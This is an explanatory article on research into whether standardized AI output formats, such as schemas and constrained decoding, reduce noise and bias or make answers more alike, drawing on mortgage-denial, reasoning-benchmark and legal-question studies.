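# Does Standardizing AI Output Formats Reduce Bias or Make Answers More Alike?

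## What is standardized, and what bias, noise and homogenization mean

A language model can answer the same question with a few paragraphs, a single letter, a score out of ten or a set of labelled fields. Organizations that build such models into their work usually fix the form of the answer, called the output format, in advance so that software can read each answer and staff can compare cases. A fixed format can remove arbitrary differences between answers, but it can also push many answers toward the same mistake or framing. These two effects are easy to confuse because both make answers more alike.

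### A loan decision in two lines

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied, and asked for a two-line answer. On the "Decision" line, the model approved or denied the loan. On the "Reasons" line, it gave one or more of nine numbered codes, such as 1 for debt-to-income ratio, 4 for collateral and 9 for "other". Each model received two versions of every application. One described the actual neighborhood, where Black or Hispanic residents formed a majority or Asian residents made up at least 30%. The other substituted figures for a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions.

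The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt returns the same answer each time. All 267,936 answers were in the requested form, but Llama-3.1-8B still denied 54.7% of the versions set in Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 34.0% of their White counterparts, a gap of 20.6 points before rounding. Mistral-7B denied both versions at almost the same rate but gave more reasons for denying the minority version. In the same New York group, it cited "other" in 51.3% of denials for the Hispanic versions and 7.7% for the White versions.

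The experiment had no free-form arm, so it cannot show whether the two-line format widened these gaps, narrowed them or had no effect. The prompts also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood.

The nine codes come from the form lenders use to report denials to the government. For 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) instructs lenders to enter up to four codes and to write out the specific reason whenever they choose "other". The models had no space to write an explanation. The codes are coarse even on the official form. Code 3, "credit history", covers nine reasons from the bureau's sample denial letter, including bankruptcy and having no credit file.

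A common list of reasons for denial makes decisions comparable, and without it Agarwal and colleagues could not have counted who received which reason. But a list also groups different reasons under the same entry for every applicant. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that use AI that they may not rely on its checklist of reasons when those reasons don't describe the actual grounds for a denial. It pointed to existing rules against "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The bureau has since withdrawn the circular, which the accounting firm Forvis Mazars lists in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The withdrawal may not be final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).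 The underlying regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

### Five kinds of standardization

"Using a standard format" can refer to five different things, and they act at different points.

The chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. A chat model is trained with one set of markers, which software normally adds without showing them to the user. The markers are part of the input and don't set the answer's format, but they can still matter. Agarwal and colleagues used one common set for every prompt instead of each model's own. They warn that this may have changed how strongly the models attended to the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. In some of their runs, the system message contained the anti-bias instructions.

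A requested format is an instruction in words, like the one for the two lines. The model can fail to follow it, and then a program has to find the answer in whatever text the model returned.

An enforced schema leaves no such room. A schema specifies the fields an answer must contain and the values each may take. For example, it might require a decision of either "approve" or "deny" and allow up to four reasons numbered 1 to 9. Software can enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. In the mortgage experiment, Qwen2.5-7B returned between 4.5 and 6.0 reason codes per denial on average, depending on the state and the group. A schema with the lenders' limit of four would have made it drop some.

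The answer options or scale are a separate choice from the schema. The same schema can hold a list of nine reasons or thirty, and a score can run to 5 or to 100. Typed decision models, a recent kind of system, return a probability for each allowed option and generate no text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested them as judges of other models' answers.

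Finally, a rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for judging an answer. It standardizes the grounds for a judgment, whereas the other four standardize how the question and answer look. A mortgage rubric might set the debt-to-income ratio above which to deny a loan. An older example from medicine is the Apgar score, a checklist for assessing newborns' health. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that it removed almost all the disagreement among physicians.

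In practice, organizations often change several of these at once. A company that moves from free text to a form in JSON, a common data format of named fields, may also introduce a five-point scale and a list of criteria. A before-and-after comparison then cannot show which change caused any difference in the results.

### Bias and noise

The usual terms for the two kinds of error, bias and noise, come from *Noise* (2021), a book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, by the same three writers, illustrates them with a bathroom scale. The scale is biased if its readings are too high on average, and noisy if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it.

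Kahneman and colleagues' evidence on human judgment explains why organizations like templates. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same risk, but the typical difference was 55%. Kahneman and colleagues recommend guidelines, structured assessments, and averaging several independent judgments.

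Bias and noise combine in a simple way. Call the difference between a judgment and the true value its error, and the average error the bias. Each error then equals the bias plus a remainder, and the remainders average to zero. Squaring the errors and averaging them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, so noise squared is their variance. The identity needs a true value. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes the book's warning that the identity does not apply to evaluative judgments, where nobody can point to the right answer. It is therefore better suited to forecasting whether a borrower will repay than to marking an essay.

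Suppose the true score of a case is 60, and that four judgments arrive in free form and four through a template.

| | Free-form | Templated |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 68, 70, 70, 72 |
| Bias | 5 | 10 |
| Variance (noise²) | 125 | 2 |
| Mean squared error of one judgment | 25 + 125 = 150 | 100 + 2 = 102 |
| Expected squared error of an average of four | 25 + 31.25 = 56.25 | 100 + 0.5 = 100.5 |

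The template doubles the bias but is still an improvement for an organization that takes one judgment per case. The last row, which averages four fresh, independent judgments, reverses the ranking. Averaging four judgments divides the variance by four and leaves the bias unchanged, so it greatly reduces the error of the free-form process and barely changes that of the templated one. Free form is already ahead with two judgments, with an error of 87.5 against 101 for the template.

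The reversal depends on the free-form judgments being independent. If they share part of their deviation, averaging removes less of it, and in this example the template does better again once the correlation between the judgments reaches a little under one half. Using several models does not guarantee independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between typed decision models and ordinary language models that grade by rubric, and cites earlier work that found correlated errors across providers.

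Repeated judging by a single model has the same limit. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two models grade their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, and measured how often a wrong solution outscored a right one. If that happens with probability p for a given pair, the error is the sum of a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). A judge that gets a pair wrong every time therefore has no variance. As the amount of grading increased, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then stopped falling. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as grading increases further.

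Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare noise to the scatter of shots on a target seen from the back. An observer can see the scatter without knowing where the bull's-eye is, but can't see the bias. An organization that tried the template above without knowing that the true score was 60 would see the spread shrink from 30 points to 4, but would have no sign that the average had moved further from the truth.

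Whether a difference counts as noise also depends on who might have judged the case. In *Beyond cognitive biases*, an interview with Greenberg (2021), Kahneman distinguished variation within one judge, who may be harsher on a hot day, from variation between judges, some of whom are harsher every day. Language models show both. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 44.7% of the variance in scores from two small GPT models came from rerunning the same judge on the same material. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times more between judge models than between reruns of the same model. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that variation between a model's repeated outputs shrinks as models become more capable, while differences between judges remain substantial. With current models, rerun noise may therefore be a smaller problem than differences between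 judges.

Standardization can turn differences between judges from noise into bias. When cases are assigned to judges at random, a harsh judge adds noise. If an organization instead sends every case to that judge, it removes this noise, but the judge's harshness becomes a bias across all the decisions.

### What "variance-driven bias" can mean

In debates about fairness, bias also means a systematic difference in how a decision-maker treats groups. It is true only in a narrow sense that noise causes such differences and that a steadier format would remove them, though the phrase "variance-driven bias" suggests both.

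Noise can look like a disparity in a small sample. If two groups of ten applicants all have a true score of 60 and are scored with the free-form variance of 125, the gap between the group averages has a standard error of 5 points. A gap of at least that size will appear about one time in three, although the scoring treats both groups identically. With the templated variance of 2, the standard error falls to 0.63 points. An auditor with ten cases per group might well see a disparity disappear even though the treatment of both groups stayed the same.

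Testing many characteristics at once produces more false positives. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, note that ten tests at a significance threshold of 0.1 will produce an average of one significant result by chance. They had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases while varying facts that should not matter, such as the defendant's sex. At temperature 0, 14 of 15 models showed more significant effects than chance would produce.

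Reducing noise does not remove systematic bias. If a model marks one group three points lower than another, cutting the noise leaves that gap in place and makes it easier to detect. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with this: models with less consistent outputs had fewer significant biases, and so did the same models at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random. They suggest that randomness may mask bias. That is a safer reading than that randomness makes a model fairer, since noise weakens a statistical test even when the bias is unchanged.

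Lukassen and colleagues measured noise and bias separately. They sent each judge the same pair of answers twice, and then again with an irrelevant change, such as a fake citation or a swap in the order of the answers. They then subtracted the share of verdicts that flipped on plain repetition from the share that flipped after the change. The typed decision models were more consistent than language-model judges of 2026 but also more biased, much like the templated column in the table. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer format, because the typed models were trained separately and the ordinary judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict.

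Noise can create a lasting disparity when it is larger for one group and a cutoff turns scores into decisions. Suppose everyone in both groups has a true score of 60, the scores are right on average, and the cutoff is 50. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 for the first group and 5 for the second, the cutoff will reject about 16% of the first group and 2% of the second. A format that made the first group's scores less noisy would narrow that gap.

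### Four levels of homogenization

Homogenization means that answers, decisions or people's own writing become more alike. This is not always harmful. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is *unwanted* variability, which hurts an organization that means to speak with one voice, but that nobody wants identical film reviewers or a team of experts who all see the same thing. Similarity at one level is also weak evidence of similarity at the next.

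The narrowest level is repeated answers from one model to one prompt, which were identical by design in the mortgage experiment. A second level is answers from different models, which varied a lot in the same experiment. Under the same two-line format, the extra reasons for minority neighborhoods were mostly collateral with Llama-3.1-8B, insufficient cash with a related finance-trained model, and collateral and "other" with Mistral-7B.

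A third level is outcomes across institutions, meaning whether a person rejected by one lender, employer or agency will be rejected by all of them. Monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on one system or on shared components, makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lenders that run the same model can reach different decisions if they set different cutoffs, and lenders that use different models can still reject the same applicant. According to figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and 63% of those relied on third-party products.

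The last level is the writing and opinions of the people who use these systems. Users may copy a templated draft, rework it or throw it away, so a narrow range of model answers does not by itself show that users have begun to write or think alike. Showing that requires evidence of what users write and believe.

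## How a format is imposed on a model, and what it does to reasoning

In the mortgage experiment, the researchers asked for the two-line format in words, and every answer followed it. Many developers want a firmer guarantee, because a program written to read a field named "decision" fails when the model returns a paragraph. They can choose among several methods, which differ in how much they let the model reason. A model writes its reasoning and its answer as one stream of tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it. A format that shortens the reasoning, or moves it after the answer, can therefore change the answer.

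### From a request to a guarantee

The simplest method is to ask for the format in the prompt, perhaps with an example. The model can still add a sentence before the JSON or leave out a bracket. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that six open models returned valid output only 55.7% of the time when given only the request.

JSON mode is a setting in a provider's API, the interface through which software calls the model. It is meant to make the output valid JSON, but it doesn't determine which fields appear or in what order.

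With function calling, the developer describes a function, such as one that records a loan decision, and lists the arguments it takes. The model then returns values for those arguments, which the developer's software passes to the function. The developer can let the model decide whether to call the function or force it to do so on every request.

Constrained decoding is the strictest method. The developer supplies a schema or a grammar (a set of formal rules for which strings are valid), and software enforces it at each step by blocking, or "masking", tokens that would break the rules.

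*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared the first three methods on 100 hard competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 60% in free-form text and 51% in JSON mode, a gap that could be due to chance. It solved 34% when prompted for a long JSON schema and 10% when forced to call a function, where it returned the arguments without showing any working first. When the function call was optional, it solved 57% and called the function on only 8 problems.

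### How masking changes the probabilities

Let s be the text so far, t a possible next token and P the model's own probability. Masking replaces P with:

P_mask(t | s) = P(t | s) × valid(s, t) / Z(s)

Here valid(s, t) is 1 if at least one valid output begins with s followed by t, and 0 otherwise. Z(s) is the total probability of the permitted tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

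A different formula gives the model's own distribution over valid outputs. For a complete output w:

P_valid(w) = P(w) × valid(w) / (sum of P over all valid outputs)

Masking rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas this formula rescales them once, over complete outputs. The two results can differ widely. Suppose only two outputs are valid, "Ax" and "By", and each letter is one token. The model starts with A 90% of the time, but after A it writes x only 1% of the time. It starts with B 10% of the time, and after B it writes y 90% of the time.

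| Output | No constraint | Masking | Model's own distribution over valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| By | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| Anything invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

The mask permits both A and B because either can begin a valid output, and the model picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask permits only x, so the model must write x, which it would almost never do without the mask. At temperature 0, masking therefore returns Ax every time, even though By is ten times as probable under the model's own distribution.

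Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call the missing term expected future grammaticality. It is the chance that the model, continuing freely after a given token, would end up with a valid output. To sample correctly one token at a time, software would have to multiply each token's probability by this chance. The chance is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the correct ratio of one to ten. Masking treats both chances as 1. In general nobody can compute the exact values, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

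Park and colleagues also produced the distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and without a constraint it got this right about 90% of the time. They then enforced a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Under this grammar, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. Whenever the model began with 0, the grammar allowed only 00000.

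Rejection sampling avoids this problem. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes it, software lets the model write freely, discards invalid outputs and tries again. This would take about ten attempts on average in the example above, and could take far more for a long output under a strict grammar. Park and colleagues propose a compromise that starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, their algorithm records how much probability the model gave to invalid continuations and lowers the weight of the tokens that led there. With enough samples, it converges on the correct distribution.

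Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never makes a valid correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. The apparent conflict with Park and colleagues comes from different baselines. In the example, if By is correct, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%. Park and colleagues compare that 10% with the 91% that By would get if the model's valid outputs kept their relative probabilities. The 91% is the right baseline for an organization that discards invalid answers and retries, and the 9% is right for one that gets a single attempt and counts an invalid answer as a failure.

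The example is extreme because its model rarely produces valid output without the mask. When a model already assigns almost all its probability to permitted tokens, Z is close to 1 at every step and the mask changes little. The amount of distortion therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the schema.

### The first dispute over reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that required formats damaged reasoning. They tested five models on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, on tracking shuffled objects, and on joining the last letters of several names. The models generally did worse under stricter formats. On GSM8K, specifying a schema instead of just asking for JSON lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 74.7% to 49.3% and that of Llama-3-8B from 64.7% to 48.9%. The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed.

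Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. In the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field, so the model gave its answer before writing any reasoning that could have affected it.

Classification accuracy, by contrast, often improved under format restrictions. JSON mode substantially improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses, for instance. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers gives a model fewer ways to make mistakes. They also found a smaller drop in reasoning accuracy when they tested OpenAI's newer schema enforcement on GPT-4o-mini. With the schema, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, against 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better than it had in free text on the last-letter task.

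Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published on November 20, 2024, on the blog of .txt. The company makes Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Kurt's main objection was that the free-text and JSON conditions used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not mention JSON or describe any tool. Kurt also argued that JSON mode is a product of fine-tuning, or additional training, and should not stand in for constrained decoding.

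Another objection concerned scoring. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract the final answers. Kurt scored one set of their recorded free-text responses in three ways. The score was 35% correct with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns, so the scoring method alone changed the result by as much as 26 points.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts. Constrained decoding scored slightly higher than unconstrained decoding on all three, with 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so its four-point gain is about six answers. Still, the reruns are evidence against a large loss from masking on these tasks.

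These results provide less evidence about whether asking for JSON lowers scores. In the last-letter comparison, the prompt requested JSON both with and without the mask, so any drop caused by the request would have affected both scores. The schema also accepted only four capital letters as an answer, which ruled out some wrong answers as well as malformed ones.

### Separating the request from the mask

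Lee and colleagues measured the two losses separately. They define the format tax as a model's performance in free-form text minus its performance in a required format. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. The formats put the reasoning before the answer, so the answer-first order that hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot explain the results.

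Testing the open models on the three reasoning tasks in four formats, with and without a mask, gave 144 comparisons. The format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of them and raised it in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the 72 losses, logic puzzles for 26 and science for 6. The science test was smaller, which made a loss of the same size harder to detect.

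Most of the drop in accuracy came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Adding the mask to the same prompt lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect appeared without the mask. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

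One possible explanation is that formats shorten the model's working. In about 110,000 paired answers, 71% of the formatted ones were shorter than their free-form versions. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format changed the length most, in either direction. This is a correlation, and the length of an answer also depends on the question.

Requesting LaTeX also lowered scores on the writing assignments, which an LLM judge graded, by 4.8 to 15.7 points depending on the model. Lee and colleagues suspected that the markup itself might be lowering the scores, so they stripped it out and had the remaining prose scored again. The losses then ranged from 4.0 to 16.1 points. Qwen3-8B's loss shrank from 13.7 points to 10.1, so markup may explain part of that model's loss, but most of the decline was in the writing itself.

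Most of the newer commercial models did not reason less accurately with a format. When Lee and colleagues only requested a format, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. It fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5-nano. On logic puzzles, the template seems to have helped GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast keep track of the constraints, because many of their free-form failures were real reasoning errors.

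GPT-5.4-nano's score on the mathematics problems fell by 59.4 points when a mask enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. Enforcing JSON did not cause a similar drop. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had trained the model for JSON and the training did not carry over to other grammars.

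### Long schemas and spare capacity

A prompt that requests JSON is usually longer and more demanding than "think step by step", and this alone could lower accuracy. Fan controlled for this with a detailed prose prompt that had the same instructions as the JSON prompt (state the problem, list the known values, choose an approach and verify each step) but left the answer's format open. The table gives accuracy on the hard mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

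| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra detail lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, although the two models were equally accurate with the short prompt. Fan attributes the difference to spare capacity. On the problems that both models solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665, so Haiku had less room for the additional fields.

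Much of Haiku's drop in accuracy came from the limit on answer length. Fan capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers reached the cap. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than five points below its free-form score. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and still lost 28 points, so cut-off answers cannot explain all of the loss. Fan proposes that producing the format competes with reasoning inside the model, but did not examine any model's internals to test this.

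Sonnet's apparent immunity may not be reliable. In a separate experiment with the same long schema, Sonnet first scored 93%, but reruns later scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's systems, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. An organization relying on such a model would see the same drop whatever the cause.

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for US high school students. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free-form text to 91.0% in JSON. Opus solved ten problems only in free-form text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Combining these results with those from a set of science questions gave p = 0.024, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory. The result is a reason to test strong models on harder problems before concluding that JSON does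 not reduce their accuracy.

### Two results that point elsewhere

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found that the output format had no detectable causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. They had GPT-4o answer eight sets of questions in plain text and in three data formats, JSON, XML and YAML. They also varied the wording of the system message to separate the influence of the instructions from that of the format.

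The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. The five exceptions came from three combinations. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%. YAML lowered it on a coding task from 83.1% to 79.1%, but raised it on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%. At the looser threshold of 0.1, chance alone would produce two or three significant results among 24, so the data are compatible with format having no effect.

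They don't rule one out, however. GPT-4o scored around 95% or higher in plain text on three of the eight tasks, which left little room for improvement, and the questions may have been too easy to reveal a cost. On another task about running computer systems, JSON scored 33% against 25% for plain text, but even that gap was not significant. Small models were more sensitive to format, with an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently resistant.

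In the book *Inference for Reasoning Models* (first edition, August 2026), Verma did find that imposing a format hurt reasoning, but attributed the harm to the mask. Verma ran three open models on 200 GSM8K problems, five times each.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

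Requesting JSON raised the scores of two of the models and lowered Llama's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered Qwen's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss's by 4.4 and Llama's by 25.3, although Verma regards the gpt-oss figure as noisy.

An earlier run shows how easily such an experiment can go wrong. Qwen scored only 27.2% in free-form text because Verma had left on its "thinking" mode, in which a model writes a long stretch of reasoning before its visible answer. The token limit cut most responses off before the answer.

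In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about masks. They tested eleven open models with and without a mask, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and found that masking matched or beat unconstrained generation. In one test on the last-letter task, a second model extracted answers from reasoning written by the first. Masking the extraction step raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% when the reasoning came from Qwen3-1.7B, and from 86.8% to 89.9% when it came from Qwen3.5-9B.

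### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement about masks comes from how researchers score malformed answers. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the required format. Lee and colleagues try to recover it, because they want to measure reasoning separately from whether the model follows the format. Masking should not lower expected accuracy for a given prompt under Nguyen and colleagues' scoring, since every valid answer keeps or gains probability. It can lower accuracy under Lee and colleagues' scoring, because it removes malformed answers that would have counted as correct.

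Unless the software was at fault, Llama-3.1-8B's 25 points must therefore have come from answers that broke the enforced grammar but that the scorer still counted as correct. Such an answer might plausibly work through the problem in prose before giving the JSON, and a mask that requires an opening bracket as the first character eliminates that prose. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the reasoning stays the same.

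A grammar can also rule out useful content by accident. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used for the mathematics problems didn't allow angle brackets inside the reasoning, so a model could not write an inequality such as y > 0 in the usual way. They don't report how much this affected the results.

Problem difficulty explains some of the disagreement among studies about format requests. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B lost about 9 points on Lee and colleagues' competition problems but gained 4 on Verma's school problems. Fan found no significant effect on GSM8K for any of four models, but GPT-4o, which Yuan and colleagues found stable, lost 12 points on Fan's harder test.

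The size of the schema also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5's score did not fall in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but it fell 36 points in Fan's. Lee and colleagues used a simple template of reasoning and answer, while Fan's main schema took 1,774 characters to describe and came with the tight token limit. When Fan gave Haiku a light schema with a single reasoning field, the model scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-form result.

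A schema can also have too few fields. When Fan tried one that contained only the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17.0%, compared with 58.7% when the schema had one field for reasoning. GPT-4o had to answer before doing any reasoning, the same problem that Tam and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo's reversed fields.

These explanations fit the published numbers, but no experiment has varied all the factors together, and none of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that training can remove most of the harm to reasoning from a simple format request. Fan's results suggest that a long schema or a hard enough problem may bring some of it back.

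### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If accuracy falls because a model is reasoning and formatting at the same time, the model should do better when it finishes reasoning first. Fan tested this by telling models to solve the problem in ordinary prose and then convert the solution to JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free-form text. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. The change recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

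Telling GPT-4o to work in two phases probably also improved its reasoning, since it scored 58.3% with the new instructions and 53.0% with the short free-form prompt.

Lee and colleagues used two separate calls to the model. The first asked for an answer without mentioning a format, and the second asked the model to reformat it. Compared with doing both in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. Thinking mode, which separates the two jobs within a single call, improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11. For writing, two calls recovered part of the lost quality, while thinking mode did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

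The second call adds delay and uses roughly twice as many tokens in total, which may be worthwhile for a difficult credit decision but wasteful for copying a date from an invoice. Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter results show that the second step is also a good place for a mask, because the reasoning is already complete and the mask can only affect how the model writes out the result.

Even then, a valid format is weak evidence that the content is right. Verma tested function calls with and without an enforced schema. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and the schema did not make any more of them correct.

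### Lost accuracy and bias

None of these experiments tested whether formats make a model's errors lean in one direction. If a format caused a lender's model to get 5% more of its decisions wrong, the extra errors could be an even mix of mistaken approvals and mistaken denials, or nearly all denials of applicants from one group. The accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

Most of the test questions could not have revealed a difference between groups, because competition problems don't involve judging a person. Fan examined 81 problems that models solved in free-form text but missed in JSON. The model skipped part of the reasoning in 30, made an arithmetic error in 22, and took a wrong approach in 21. This classification does not address whether the wrong answers erred in the same direction. Tam and colleagues came closer to the subject with a task on classifying stereotypes, but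 they scored it only for accuracy. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that requesting a format can also shift answers to open questions toward the most common reply, but those questions had many equally valid answers.

Masking does give a specific reason to look for directional errors, because its distortion is systematic. In the Ax and By example, it favors Ax every time. If a loan schema permitted only "approve" and "deny", the mask would turn a model's usual answer of "approve if the appraisal confirms the value" into a plain approval, and "deny unless the applicant documents more income" into a plain denial. If the model gave one group more conditional approvals and another more conditional denials, the schema would widen the gap between them. To detect this, researchers would need to run the same applications with and without the mask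 and compare the decisions by group.

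## Whether a fixed output format makes decisions steadier or fairer

Organizations want a model to decide the same case the same way every time and to treat similar people alike. There is little direct evidence so far that a fixed output format helps with either, although it leaves the model less room to vary. Models give contradictory answers even when only two answers are possible, and a model whose answers are consistent can still be influenced by details that should not matter.

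### The same dispute, twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three commercial models the same 500 legal disputes 20 times each to measure how steady their answers were. To make the disputes hard, they drew them from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder to recognize.

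Even at a temperature of 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet backed each side at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The o1 model, which runs at a fixed temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. This measure is strict, since one deviating answer in 20 makes a question count as unstable.

Commercial services don't guarantee identical answers even at temperature 0. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that servers may differ slightly in how they round numbers or the order in which they add them. Such a difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

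A legal expert compared opposing answers from different runs of the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave the arguments different weight. For example, one dispute depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the same model answered yes in some runs and no in others.

A stricter answer format would probably not have removed this instability. The models reasoned step by step in prose, and a second call then requested the party that should prevail, so the final answer was already a choice between two names. Putting that name in a JSON field would have made the contradictions easier to count but no less frequent. Requesting only the name, without the analysis, might have produced steadier answers, but the researchers didn't test this, and Fan's answer-only schema shows how much it can reduce accuracy.

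Steadiness was also a poor guide to accuracy. Claude was by far the steadiest of the three models but agreed with the court in 52.9% of its answers, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o.

These models are now about two years old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 500 disputes on newer ones. Tests on other tasks suggest that newer models often give the same answer when asked again. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models each judged Korean customer-support dialogues against written rules three times. Agreement between a model's own runs ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Those dialogues may have been easier to judge than split appeals, so the results don't show that newer models would be consistent on the legal disputes.

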